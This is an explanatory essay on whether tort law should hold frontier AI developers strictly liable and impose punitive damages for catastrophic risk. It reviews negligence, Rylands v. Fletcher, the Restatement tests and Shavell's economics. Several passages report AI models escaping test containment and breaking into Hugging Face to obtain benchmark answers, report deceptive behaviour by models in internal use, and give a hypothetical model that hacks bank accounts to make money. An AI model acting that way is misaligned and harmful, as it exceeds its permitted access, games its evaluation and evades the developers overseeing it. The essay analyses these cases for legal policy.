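# Strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic AI harms

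## How tort law assigns the cost of accidents

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury, for wrongs other than breach of contract. It covers car crashes, medical malpractice and exploding bottles. Some legal scholars, advocates and legislators now want to change it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They want developers to pay for catastrophic harm even if they were careful, a rule called strict liability. Some also want courts to award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, for catastrophes that a developer risked but that did not happen. Both proposals depart from the rules American courts normally apply to accidents.

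Judges made most of the rules of tort law, case by case. Each US state has its own version, though *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats the versions as closely related. A legislature can change any of these rules by statute.

### Why companies take too much unpaid risk

Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives people a reason to be careful. The argument over catastrophic AI harm is mostly about this incentive, because after a large enough disaster nobody could pay the victims.

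Gabriel Weil, the law professor who put strict liability and punitive damages together in 2024, explained the economics in a podcast interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. If OpenAI sells a customer a product that might injure someone else, that person had no part in the sale, and the price does not reflect the risk. Economists call such a cost a negative externality. Companies tend to overproduce goods that create these costs, because they collect all the revenue and bear only part of the cost.

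Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss to strangers. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, is $10 million. A $2 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.7% and the expected harm to $7 million. Anyone who bore both the cost and the harm would buy it, because it prevents $3 million of expected harm for $2 million. A company that will never have to pay the strangers gains nothing from the safeguard except a better reputation and a clearer conscience. Fear for their own lives gives developers only part of the missing incentive, even if the model could destroy the world. Weil grants that people who destroyed the world would die too, but their own deaths would be a tiny share of the harm.

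Lawsuits correct externalities better when the harm is concentrated on one person than when it is spread thinly across many. A pedestrian hit by a car can sue the driver, but few of the many people slightly harmed by the car's exhaust could sensibly sue, so a fuel tax handles that harm better. Weil expects many AI harms to resemble the collision, and argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of the proposal, that many will be traceable to a specific system and the company behind it. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident that these harms will be traceable.

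### Negligence

The default rule for accidents is negligence, under which defendants are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. According to Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable precautions against injuring others, breached that duty, and caused an injury by doing so. A company owes this duty, even without a contract, to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably endanger.

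The breach must be a but-for cause of the harm, meaning the harm would not have happened without it, and a proximate cause, meaning it is closely enough connected to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Courts often decide proximate cause by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. The plaintiff must also have suffered actual damage, so a company that takes a grave risk but harms no one is not liable in negligence.

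Breach is where most of the argument happens. One influential test compares costs. Judge Learned Hand put it as an inequality in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor: leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the relevant figure is the reduction:

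B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ and P₁ are the chances of the accident without it and with it, and L is the loss. In the example above, B is $2 million and the right-hand side is (0.01 − 0.007) × $1 billion, or $3 million, so leaving out the safeguard is negligent. A further safeguard that cost $4 million and cut the chance from 0.7% to 0.5% would reduce expected harm by only $2 million, so the company could reasonably leave it out.

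The threat of a verdict gives the company a financial reason to install the first safeguard. The safeguard costs $2 million, and without it the company would expect to pay $3 million in damages, even if it were liable only for the accidents the safeguard would have prevented.

Real trials are rarely this neat, and courts rely on precedent, expert opinion and some useful shortcuts that van der Merwe and colleagues describe. Violating a statute meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred is powerful or even conclusive evidence of breach, and falling short of the industry's own safety standards is strong evidence. Complying with regulations is usually not enough to clear a defendant.

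The plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes this as extremely hard for advanced AI. Current law does not count declining to build or release the system as such a precaution. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic about plaintiffs' chances. When a model behaves egregiously, say by urging a teenager toward suicide, Ramakrishnan expects the plaintiff to find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, and worries more about the expense and uncertainty of the search. That seems right when the failure was easy to foresee, as in the suicide example, but it is less reassuring when nobody, including the developer, had seen that kind of failure before.

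### Strict liability, and how much of an activity to do

Under strict liability, the plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage but not breach, so the defendant's carefulness is no defense. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person struck by rubble from nearby blasting and a person who loses a hand to a neighbor's pet tiger. The blaster and the tiger's owner must pay because blasting and keeping tigers are abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay highly risky even when people do them with care.

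In the simple model, a company takes the same care under strict liability as under negligence. A strictly liable company would still buy the $2 million safeguard, because it saves $3 million in expected damages, and would still refuse the $4 million one, because it saves only $2 million. But strict liability makes the company bear the $7 million of expected harm that remains after reasonable care, which the victims would bear under negligence.

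Economists who study tort law distinguish the care level, how carefully someone does something, from the activity level, how much of it they do or whether they do it at all. A motorist's care level includes not texting at the wheel, and the activity level is the number of trips. Negligence law mostly leaves the activity level alone. A court will look closely at how the motorist drove but hardly ever ask whether the trip was worth making.

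Suppose the model in the example would earn its developer $5 million before the cost of safeguards. Under negligence, the developer buys the first safeguard, keeps $3 million and releases the model. Under strict liability, it also faces $7 million in expected damages, so it would lose $4 million on average by releasing the model. It does better to hold the model back until it finds a cheaper way to make it safe. On these figures, that is also the right decision for society. But suppose the model would also bring other people $10 million of benefits for which the developer collects nothing. Release would then produce a net gain of $6 million for society, but strict liability would still lead the developer to hold the model back. Much of Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability for AI depends on such gains, called externalized benefits.

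### Defective products

A person hurt by a defective product can sue under products liability, a separate body of rules that Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes as an evolving mixture of tort and contract law. Van der Merwe and colleagues think products liability, which lawyers sometimes call strict, is more accurately described as a mix of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, with the balance varying by state. If a bottle explodes because of a manufacturing flaw, the maker is usually liable however good its quality control was. If the bottle was made as designed and the plaintiff argues that the design was defective, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is hard to distinguish from asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Courts in some states also ask whether the product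 was as safe as consumers would expect.

The distinction could matter a good deal for AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that a model's egregious flaws count as manufacturing defects, the category in which liability is most clearly strict. Even a plaintiff who persuaded a court that a model is a product might then have to prove that its design was defective, under a test close to negligence.

### Compensatory and punitive damages

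A plaintiff who wins normally gets compensatory damages, which in theory leave the plaintiff indifferent between having both the injury and the money and having neither. Damages fall short of this when the victim dies because, as Weil told Filan, American awards do not count the value of the victim's life to the victim.

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter. One reason for them is that compensation alone can leave wrongdoing profitable. If a company injures four people equally and only one of them sues successfully, it pays for a quarter of the harm. A punitive award of three times the compensation would make it pay for the full amount. Courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and do not award them for ordinary negligence or for harm caused without fault. According to Weil, there is no precedent for calculating them from harm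 that could have happened but did not.

### What someone injured by an AI model can claim now

Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. But negligence covers a wide range of cases, and Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that a developer that failed to take due care would be liable in three hypothetical ones. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts to do so. In the third, a developer releases a system without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

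Negligence law is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan notes that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer owes the customer no duty of care under current doctrine, and the customer may have nobody to sue. This gap matters less for catastrophes, which usually involve deaths or physical destruction.

Whether the victim could also use products liability depends on whether software is a product or a service, which no state court has clearly settled. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and the most common answer seemed to be that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. A federal trial court in Florida later reached a different conclusion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The company argued that its chatbot app was software, not a tangible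 good, but on May 21, 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the court treated the app as a product because the complaint traced the harm to alleged defects in the app's design.

That is one trial court's reading, and a federal court's view of state law does not bind the state's own judges. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Other developers still contest the point. Google argued in May 2026 that products liability is a poor fit for a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has told another federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. A state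 court may decide the question sooner in California, where a judge has coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes that coordination as a sign that large-scale products litigation over AI has begun.

Even if AI models clearly counted as products, products liability would not cover some of the more worrying cases. It applies to commercial sale or distribution, so on Ramakrishnan's reading it would not reach a model that a company uses only internally, a stolen model, or many of the models that developers give away for anyone to download. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. The victim of a similar escape would probably have to rely on negligence.

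The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the common law judges often follow, began a project on AI liability in 2024. Its lead scholar, Mark Geistfeld, said then that there were too few cases for such a summary, according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute is instead drafting principles, limited to bodily injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan is now a reporter for the project alongside Geistfeld.

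### Weil's two gaps

Weil (2024) combined the two proposals in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a draft article dated January 13, 2024. Weil has since retitled it *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027. The article identifies two gaps in current law: the need to prove fault and the narrow reach of punitive damages. Weil would close the first by applying strict liability to a class of AI harms. The second matters because, in Weil's view, most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes so large that no developer or insurer could pay for them, or no court would be left to order payment. Compensatory damages cannot deter a company from taking that uninsurable risk. Weil would therefore have courts make companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive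 damages in smaller cases where the same kind of failure did limited harm, without requiring malice or recklessness.

Weil is confident about the description of existing law but calls the remedies, strict liability and punitive damages, much more controversial. Van der Merwe and colleagues treat tort law as secondary to regulation, and *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is a direct reply. Weil argues that courts could introduce strict liability on their own by treating the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, but that the proposed punitive damages would more likely need a statute.

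## Whether developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity

Judges have extended the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to new technologies before, as Weil wants them to do for frontier AI. They have also refused to apply it to driving cars, selling guns and shipping toxic chemicals by rail, and AI developers could borrow the reasons they gave. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, expects a plaintiff to try the argument in court sooner or later. ("Ultrahazardous" is another word for abnormally dangerous.)

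### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

The rule comes from an English dispute over a flooded coal mine. Around 1860, workmen dug a reservoir for Rylands, a cotton mill owner, on top of disused mine shafts. Nobody had filled the shafts in properly, and they connected underground with a coal mine belonging to Fletcher. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close the mine. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) recounts that Fletcher eventually won in the House of Lords even though Rylands had not known about the connection.

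In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, Lord Blackburn, a judge in the court below, stated that anyone who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it at their own risk, and must normally pay for the damage that naturally follows from its escape. The judges had reason to take escapes seriously, since two municipal reservoirs had burst within recent memory and killed more than 300 people. In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, an early version of the modern requirement that the activity be uncommon.

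Later English cases added that the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, though not how it would come about. This could help someone injured by an AI model, because a developer might well foresee that a model could attack other people's computers without foreseeing how.

English courts have since confined *Rylands* to isolated escapes from land, but American courts built a broader doctrine on it. The American Law Institute's summaries of the common law are called Restatements, and Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, describes the 1977 version, the Second Restatement of Torts, as the one most courts apply. Section 520 lists six factors:

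- whether there is a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
- whether the resulting harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A court does not have to find all six factors, but one is not enough. Henson notes that most courts first consider whether reasonable care would reduce the risk enough, and if it would, they apply negligence instead of strict liability. The judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so a jury does not have to decide this again in each case.

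Section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor, so a developer would find it harder to use a model's benefits as a defense.

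### Blasting and a leaking tank car

Blasting meets both tests easily. A skilled crew can measure the charge, clear the site, and still send a rock through a neighbor's roof. Few people blast, and the neighbors can do little to protect themselves. Blasting is useful, but the blaster still has to pay for the harm it causes. The Second Restatement's comments, which Henson quotes, describe the rule as making a dangerous enterprise "pay its way".

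American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, avoided strict liability for a spill that at first seems to warrant it more than many blasting accidents do. In January 1979 the company shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, by rail from Louisiana toward New Jersey. The tank car leaked in a switching yard near Chicago, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes. The Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, spent almost $1 million on decontamination and sued American Cyanamid to recover the money.

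The trial judge held American Cyanamid strictly liable, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 1990. Judge Richard Posner's opinion reasoned that acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained tank car. The car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect its outlet, and ordinary negligence law could deter that. Posner also asked whether strict liability might push companies to send such chemicals around cities. He doubted it, since the main railroad lines meet in cities and a detour would mean a longer trip on worse track. Although the chemical was dangerous, Posner called abnormal danger "a property not of substances, but of activities", a line that Henson quotes.

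Posner contrasted the tank car with a balloon that came down in a vegetable garden, where a crowd trampled the crops. A New York court held the balloonist liable in 1822. Nobody then knew how to steer a balloon, so more care would not have helped much. Balloonists could better prevent such accidents by flying somewhere else or less often.

### Whether reasonable care removes the risk

Much therefore depends on whether reasonable care would make frontier AI safe, as with the tank car, or would leave a serious risk, as with the balloon. Weil thinks it is like the balloon. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". A developer could follow all of those practices and still release a model that someone uses to shut down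 a city's power grid.

Porcaro reaches the same conclusion from developers' reports on their own models. The models are quickly getting better at exploiting security flaws, and their safeguards are imperfect, so advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. That is probably true, but driving also creates risk that nobody can fully remove. Under either Restatement, the remaining risk must be unusually large, and Porcaro does not show how large it is.

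Henson relies more on the argument that even the people who build AI systems do not fully understand what they can do. The article's test case is a program hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, an older and much narrower system than a frontier model. It predicted patients' future costs and treated them as a measure of need. Black patients had historically spent less on health care, so the program tended to pass over them even when they were sicker than the white patients it chose. Henson argues that no amount of care by physicians could have corrected this, because they could not see the data behind the scores and even the program's creators had not noticed the problem.

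This example seems closer to the tank car. Outside researchers found the flaw in 2019 by comparing patients' scores with their health, and the company could have made the same comparison. A developer's ignorance of a risk supports strict liability when diligent testing would not have revealed the risk. That is easier to argue for a frontier model whose abilities keep surprising its testers.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave Weil and Porcaro better evidence. By late August, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. The AI Security Institute is a government body that specializes in testing dangerous models, so its failure is some reason to doubt that ordinary care is enough, though it is possible that all four were careless.

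The answer may also differ between training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it. Training alone does little harm to outsiders unless the model later gets out or somebody steals it. Ramakrishnan counts poor protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, among the ways a developer can enable misuse. Better security reduces this risk, so negligence law can deal with much of it, though a company might take every reasonable precaution and still lose its weights to a hostile government.

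Developers use their most powerful models internally to speed up AI research and to test and monitor other models. The main worry is that a model will act against the developer's wishes. Ramakrishnan reports that models in internal use have behaved deceptively, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the more dramatic laboratory experiments show. Nobody knows how to rule out such behavior, so the balloon comparison seems strongest for internal use.

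Releasing a model raises a different difficulty, because many feared catastrophes involve a criminal or terrorist who deliberately misuses it and so is not taking reasonable care. Read literally, the Third Restatement's test excludes this risk, because it counts only the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. Its comments apply the same reasoning to guns, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, and attribute the danger to a gun's improper use rather than its sale. A plaintiff could more easily argue that the risk of misuse counts under the Second Restatement, which lacks the wording about everyone taking care.

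### How large the risk is, and what kind of harm counts

An activity can be abnormally dangerous even if a catastrophe is unlikely. If one blast in 100 does $50,000 of damage despite every precaution, the expected harm is $500 per blast. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $10 million, even though the disaster is 100 times less likely than the blast damage. Under the Second Restatement's comments, a fairly slight chance of harm can make an activity abnormally dangerous if the potential harm is great enough, as in a nuclear explosion.

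The hard part is proving the one in 10,000 figure, because AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the generations of accidents from blasting. Weil argues that if courts accept that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, they should treat training and deploying it as abnormally dangerous. Weil grants that this would greatly extend existing strict liability, but argues that it fits the reasons behind the doctrine.

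A plaintiff could quote a 2023 statement, signed by the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The companies would then find it awkward to call a catastrophe unforeseeable. But the statement is a single sentence about AI in general, so it would not help a judge much in deciding how dangerous a particular model was.

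Advocates sometimes understate how hard it is to show that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the advocacy group's model bill, describes the risk of mass casualties from AI as exactly what the law has always considered abnormally dangerous. But American Cyanamid avoided strict liability for a rail car that leaked toxic chemicals near Chicago, even though that leak could also have caused a disaster.

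Strict liability covers only the kinds of harm that make an activity abnormally dangerous, so even if developing frontier AI qualified, a developer would not be strictly liable for every harm its models caused. A cyclist hit by a blasting company's truck on its way to a quarry, for example, has to prove negligence. Weil accepts a similar limit, so a developer could be strictly liable for an engineered disease but face only a negligence claim over a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis.

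Without this limit, strict liability would produce some strange results. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to more computers. Both models helped cause harm, but a court seems very unlikely to make their developers pay for that reason alone.

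The harm also has to be physical. The Second Restatement's factors concern injury to people, land and belongings, and the Third's concern physical harm. Porcaro admits that this is a problem for claims over stolen data or money, though courts might stretch the doctrine when an attack on computers leads to injuries. The requirement would be easy to meet after an AI-assisted pandemic or a power grid collapse, but it could well defeat a claim over a smaller incident that revealed the same danger.

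### Sellers and users

Courts have generally been willing to impose strict liability on people who use dangerous things but not on the companies that sell them. Ramakrishnan sees this as a serious obstacle to treating the release of a model as abnormally dangerous. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 case against a gun manufacturer, an Oregon court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use. Posner wrote similarly in the tank car case that a manufacturer does not engage in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands.

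Henson tries to avoid the problem by describing the use of AI as an activity. On this view, physicians who use the hospital program to choose patients are carrying on an activity, just as a person who pumps propane from a truck into a storage tank is. An Arkansas court held in 1978 that pumping propane was abnormally dangerous. But if the physicians are carrying on the activity, strict liability would fall on them or their hospital, and the company that built the program would again be the seller.

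A better reply is that many frontier models, unlike guns, stay under their maker's control after release. The developer runs the model on its own servers for every request, and it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model jointly and severally liable with the person who uses it, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. The argument seems reasonable for hosted models but remains untested. It is much weaker for a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, because that developer no longer runs the model or controls who uses it.

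Weil also distinguishes AI from guns because AI developers can build safeguards that block some harmful uses and leave the useful ones, while nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder. That is a good reason to expect more of AI developers than of gun makers. But if the safeguards work well, reasonable care removes most of the risk, and a court would have less reason to move beyond negligence. Weil's argument therefore requires safeguards that are effective enough to set AI apart from guns but too unreliable to make a model safe.

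When a developer uses its own model internally, there is no sale and no customer, so none of this protects it.

### Common usage

Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous. Courts do not treat driving as abnormally dangerous, even though it kills far more people than blasting, because almost everybody drives. Ramakrishnan expects this rule to become a growing problem for strict liability as dangerous capabilities spread to more developers, including ones outside the United States. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would have the powerful hacking abilities of Anthropic's new model within a year and a half.

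More developers would not necessarily make the activity common, however. Many construction and mining companies use explosives, but blasting still counts as uncommon because most people never do it. Ramakrishnan also notes that a handful of companies dominate the frontier. Even if fifty companies trained frontier models, the activity would still be more like blasting than driving. A model that seems exceptional today may be ordinary in two years, but by then the most advanced developers will be doing something else that few others can do.

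The common-usage exclusion is a bigger threat to strict liability for releasing a model. The Third Restatement's comments treat delivering electricity and gas as common, even though very few companies do it, because their wires and pipes reach most homes. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot that people use every day at work and at home. A plaintiff would answer that people have become familiar with the chatbot, not with its ability to help design a pathogen. A court could accept either description, and its choice would probably decide whether the exclusion applies.

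Henson would remove two factors from the test for AI: common usage and whether the activity suits the place. The second makes little sense for software that can act on computers anywhere. Dropping common usage would be a much larger change, because it is one of only two requirements in the Third Restatement and goes back to Lord Cairns's limit on *Rylands*. A trial judge is unlikely to drop it without help from a higher court or a legislature.

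### A rule for dangerous capabilities

A court could avoid some of these problems with a narrower rule that imposes strict liability only when the harm came from a capability that made releasing the model abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan, who opposes the idea, gives the example that designing new pathogens without human help would count as such a capability, but sending email efficiently would not.

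There is no natural point at which an ordinary programming skill becomes an abnormally dangerous one. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself and could kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars of damage. If a court calls that capability abnormally dangerous, it then has to decide about a model that can find security flaws in sophisticated software, and one that can find them only in simple software. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, and a developer needs a stronger justification for releasing the more dangerous ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law already weighs risk and justification, and does so more openly.

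This objection is right that cases in the middle of the range are hard to classify, but it may also rule out distinctions that courts already make. A reservoir and a kitchen sink both hold water that might escape, yet nobody thinks *Rylands* makes the sink's owner strictly liable. The clear cases are also the catastrophic ones that the proposal is meant to address. A court could start by applying strict liability to models that can do most of the work of a biological attack, and leave programs that check code for errors to negligence.

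Strict liability would still differ from negligence if it applied only to sufficiently dangerous models, because a developer would have to pay for a disaster even if its decision to release the model was reasonable. Whether this would make developers more careful, and whether it would keep useful models off the market, are separate questions. As an example of a useful model that might be withheld, Ramakrishnan describes one that helps attackers but helps defenders even more.

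Ramakrishnan points out that the narrow rule would leave most AI injuries to negligence. That limits the rule's scope but is hardly an argument against it. Tort law already treats blasting at a quarry differently from driving there, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm should likewise fall under different rules, including strict liability.

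Another theory would not require measuring danger. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that people wrong others when they hand over work that calls for human care to instruments that cannot care. It uses this idea to explain strict liability for blasting and extends it to injuries caused by algorithms. But the theory also covers low-risk systems, so it would be a much broader change than a rule aimed at catastrophes.

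Legislatures do not have to fit AI into the existing doctrine. Ramakrishnan accepts that a statute could declare certain capabilities abnormally dangerous. This would remove the objections about sellers and common usage, but someone would still have to define those capabilities.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were taking an internal test of their hacking abilities. They broke into some systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them on the test. OpenAI identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, but KQED cites a Bloomberg report that there were three.

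Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, according to *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, an article by the law firm Vorys. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. Porcaro cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21 and later disclosed that its models had breached several other services. The known data loss was fairly minor, consisting of answers to a hacking benchmark.

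OpenAI was using its own models. It had not sold or released the more capable one, and no customer had misused either. The cases that protect gun makers and chemical manufacturers would therefore do little for OpenAI. It was closer to Rylands, who kept something dangerous for private purposes and failed to contain it. According to UK Human Rights Blog, which considers how English law would treat the same facts, such an agent is undoubtedly likely to do mischief if it escapes.

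Common usage would not help OpenAI much either. Millions of people use chatbots, but very few organizations test the hacking abilities of unreleased frontier models. *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. A judge who defined the activity as testing models in this condition could easily call it uncommon.

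Whether reasonable care could have prevented the breach is a harder question. Porcaro calls the breach a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity, and notes that OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took almost a week to discover its involvement. Those facts could win a negligence case, but they are weaker support for strict liability because they suggest that better safeguards and closer monitoring might have prevented the breach, just as better maintenance would have prevented the leak near Chicago. The containment failures at the other organizations would better help Hugging Face show that reasonable care would not have been enough.

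OpenAI could argue that it was not careless because it underestimated its models and did not know about the weakness that let them escape. According to UK Human Rights Blog, this might defeat a negligence claim over the first escape, but it would be a poor excuse for another now that developers know what their models can do. The blog says there is a case for strict liability, because an outsider may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. But it predicts that English judges will leave the law unchanged, since most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim and trespass to goods might fill some of the gaps.

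In an American court, a strict liability claim by Hugging Face would probably fail because nobody has reported an injury or physical damage to property, and stolen benchmark answers are neither. If the models had shut down a hospital's computers and patients had died, their families could meet the requirement of physical harm. The main dispute would then be whether OpenAI could have made the test safe by taking reasonable care.

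## Whether strict liability makes developers more careful than negligence does

Suppose OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution with its hacking test and its models had escaped anyway. Under negligence it would owe nothing, so the threat of damages would give it no reason to run fewer such tests or look for better precautions. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is the standard statement of this argument. Shavell judges a liability rule by the benefits people get from an activity, minus what they spend on care and the harm from accidents. He assumes that people compare costs with benefits, and he leaves out the cost of lawsuits and any dislike of risk.

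### Precautions that courts cannot check

Both rules can make people careful. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a blasting company that can put up a $1,000 safety barrier and so cut the expected harm from $20,000 to $15,000. Under strict liability the barrier saves the company $5,000 in damages. Under negligence it saves the full $20,000, because the company is careless without the barrier and pays nothing with it. (This assumes that a careless company pays for all its accidents, not only for those the barrier would have prevented.)

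For negligence to work this well, the court has to know what the barrier costs, how much it helps and whether the company built it. Courts often know less. They may never learn how often a driver checked the mirrors, or whether a construction firm should have replaced an old crane. If people expect a court to overlook a precaution, negligence liability gives them no reason to take it. Courts can also set the standard too high, which leads people to waste money on care.

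Under strict liability, a court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, made the same point about *Rylands* in 1881. He thought the safest way to secure care was to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

This part of the argument seems to fit AI well. A court can find out whether a developer tested a model for hacking ability before releasing it. It will have more trouble judging whether the testers were skilled enough, or whether another month of testing would have been worth the delay. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply to AI because judges and juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

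### The harm that remains after reasonable care

Even if courts could check every precaution, the two rules would affect activity levels differently. Shavell imagines a driver who takes $50 worth of care on each trip and still imposes $70 of expected harm on others. Under negligence, the driver bears only the $50 and will make a trip worth $60, even though it costs society $120. Under strict liability, the driver would bear the full $120 and would not make the trip.

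Shavell cites a comment in the Third Restatement that "claims of negligence that focus on the actor's entire activity are uncommon". Shavell thinks the likely reason is that courts lack the information to decide how much driving or blasting is right.

Strict liability reduces risky business activity by raising its price. If taxi drivers are strictly liable for hitting pedestrians, fares rise to cover the expected damages and people take fewer taxis. A strictly liable AI developer would similarly charge more for access to a riskier model, and some customers would switch to a safer one.

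How much strict liability adds to the incentives under negligence depends on how much danger remains after reasonable care. If ordinary maintenance would have prevented the acrylonitrile leak near Chicago, strict liability would have given American Cyanamid little extra incentive. It would add much more for the developer of a model that stays dangerous whatever precautions the developer takes.

Shavell also grants that negligence gives victims more reason to take care. Victims bear their own losses when the injurer was careful, so pedestrians have a financial reason to wear reflective clothing and keep off busy roads. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives. Victims' incentives hardly matter for an engineered pandemic, because potential victims can do little to protect themselves and already want to stay alive.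 They matter more for cyberattacks. A company that expects an AI developer to pay for any damage may spend less on its own security, though a court could reduce the company's award if it had been careless.

### Weil's argument about emergent behavior

Weil applies Shavell's reasoning to harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Large models can develop abilities and tendencies that nobody designed, which researchers call emergent behaviors. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says that when current science can neither predict nor prevent harm from these behaviors, "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out.

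Weil argued in 2024 that negligence requires developers only to adopt well-established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards them for finding new ones. In the first example, the developer's model still carries $7 million of expected harm after the developer buys the one safeguard worth buying. Suppose a $1 million research project has an even chance of finding a free way to halve that harm. On average the project would prevent $1.75 million of harm, so a strictly liable developer would fund it. Under negligence, a developer already careful enough to avoid liability would save nothing in damages. It could even lose money, because once the new technique exists, a court may expect the company to use it.

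Weil somewhat understates what negligence law can demand. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. They could therefore find a whole industry negligent for ignoring a technique that worked. But a court can hardly blame a company for not using a technique that nobody has invented, and it would probably be reluctant to decide how much research the company should have done.

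### Whether releasing a model can itself be negligent

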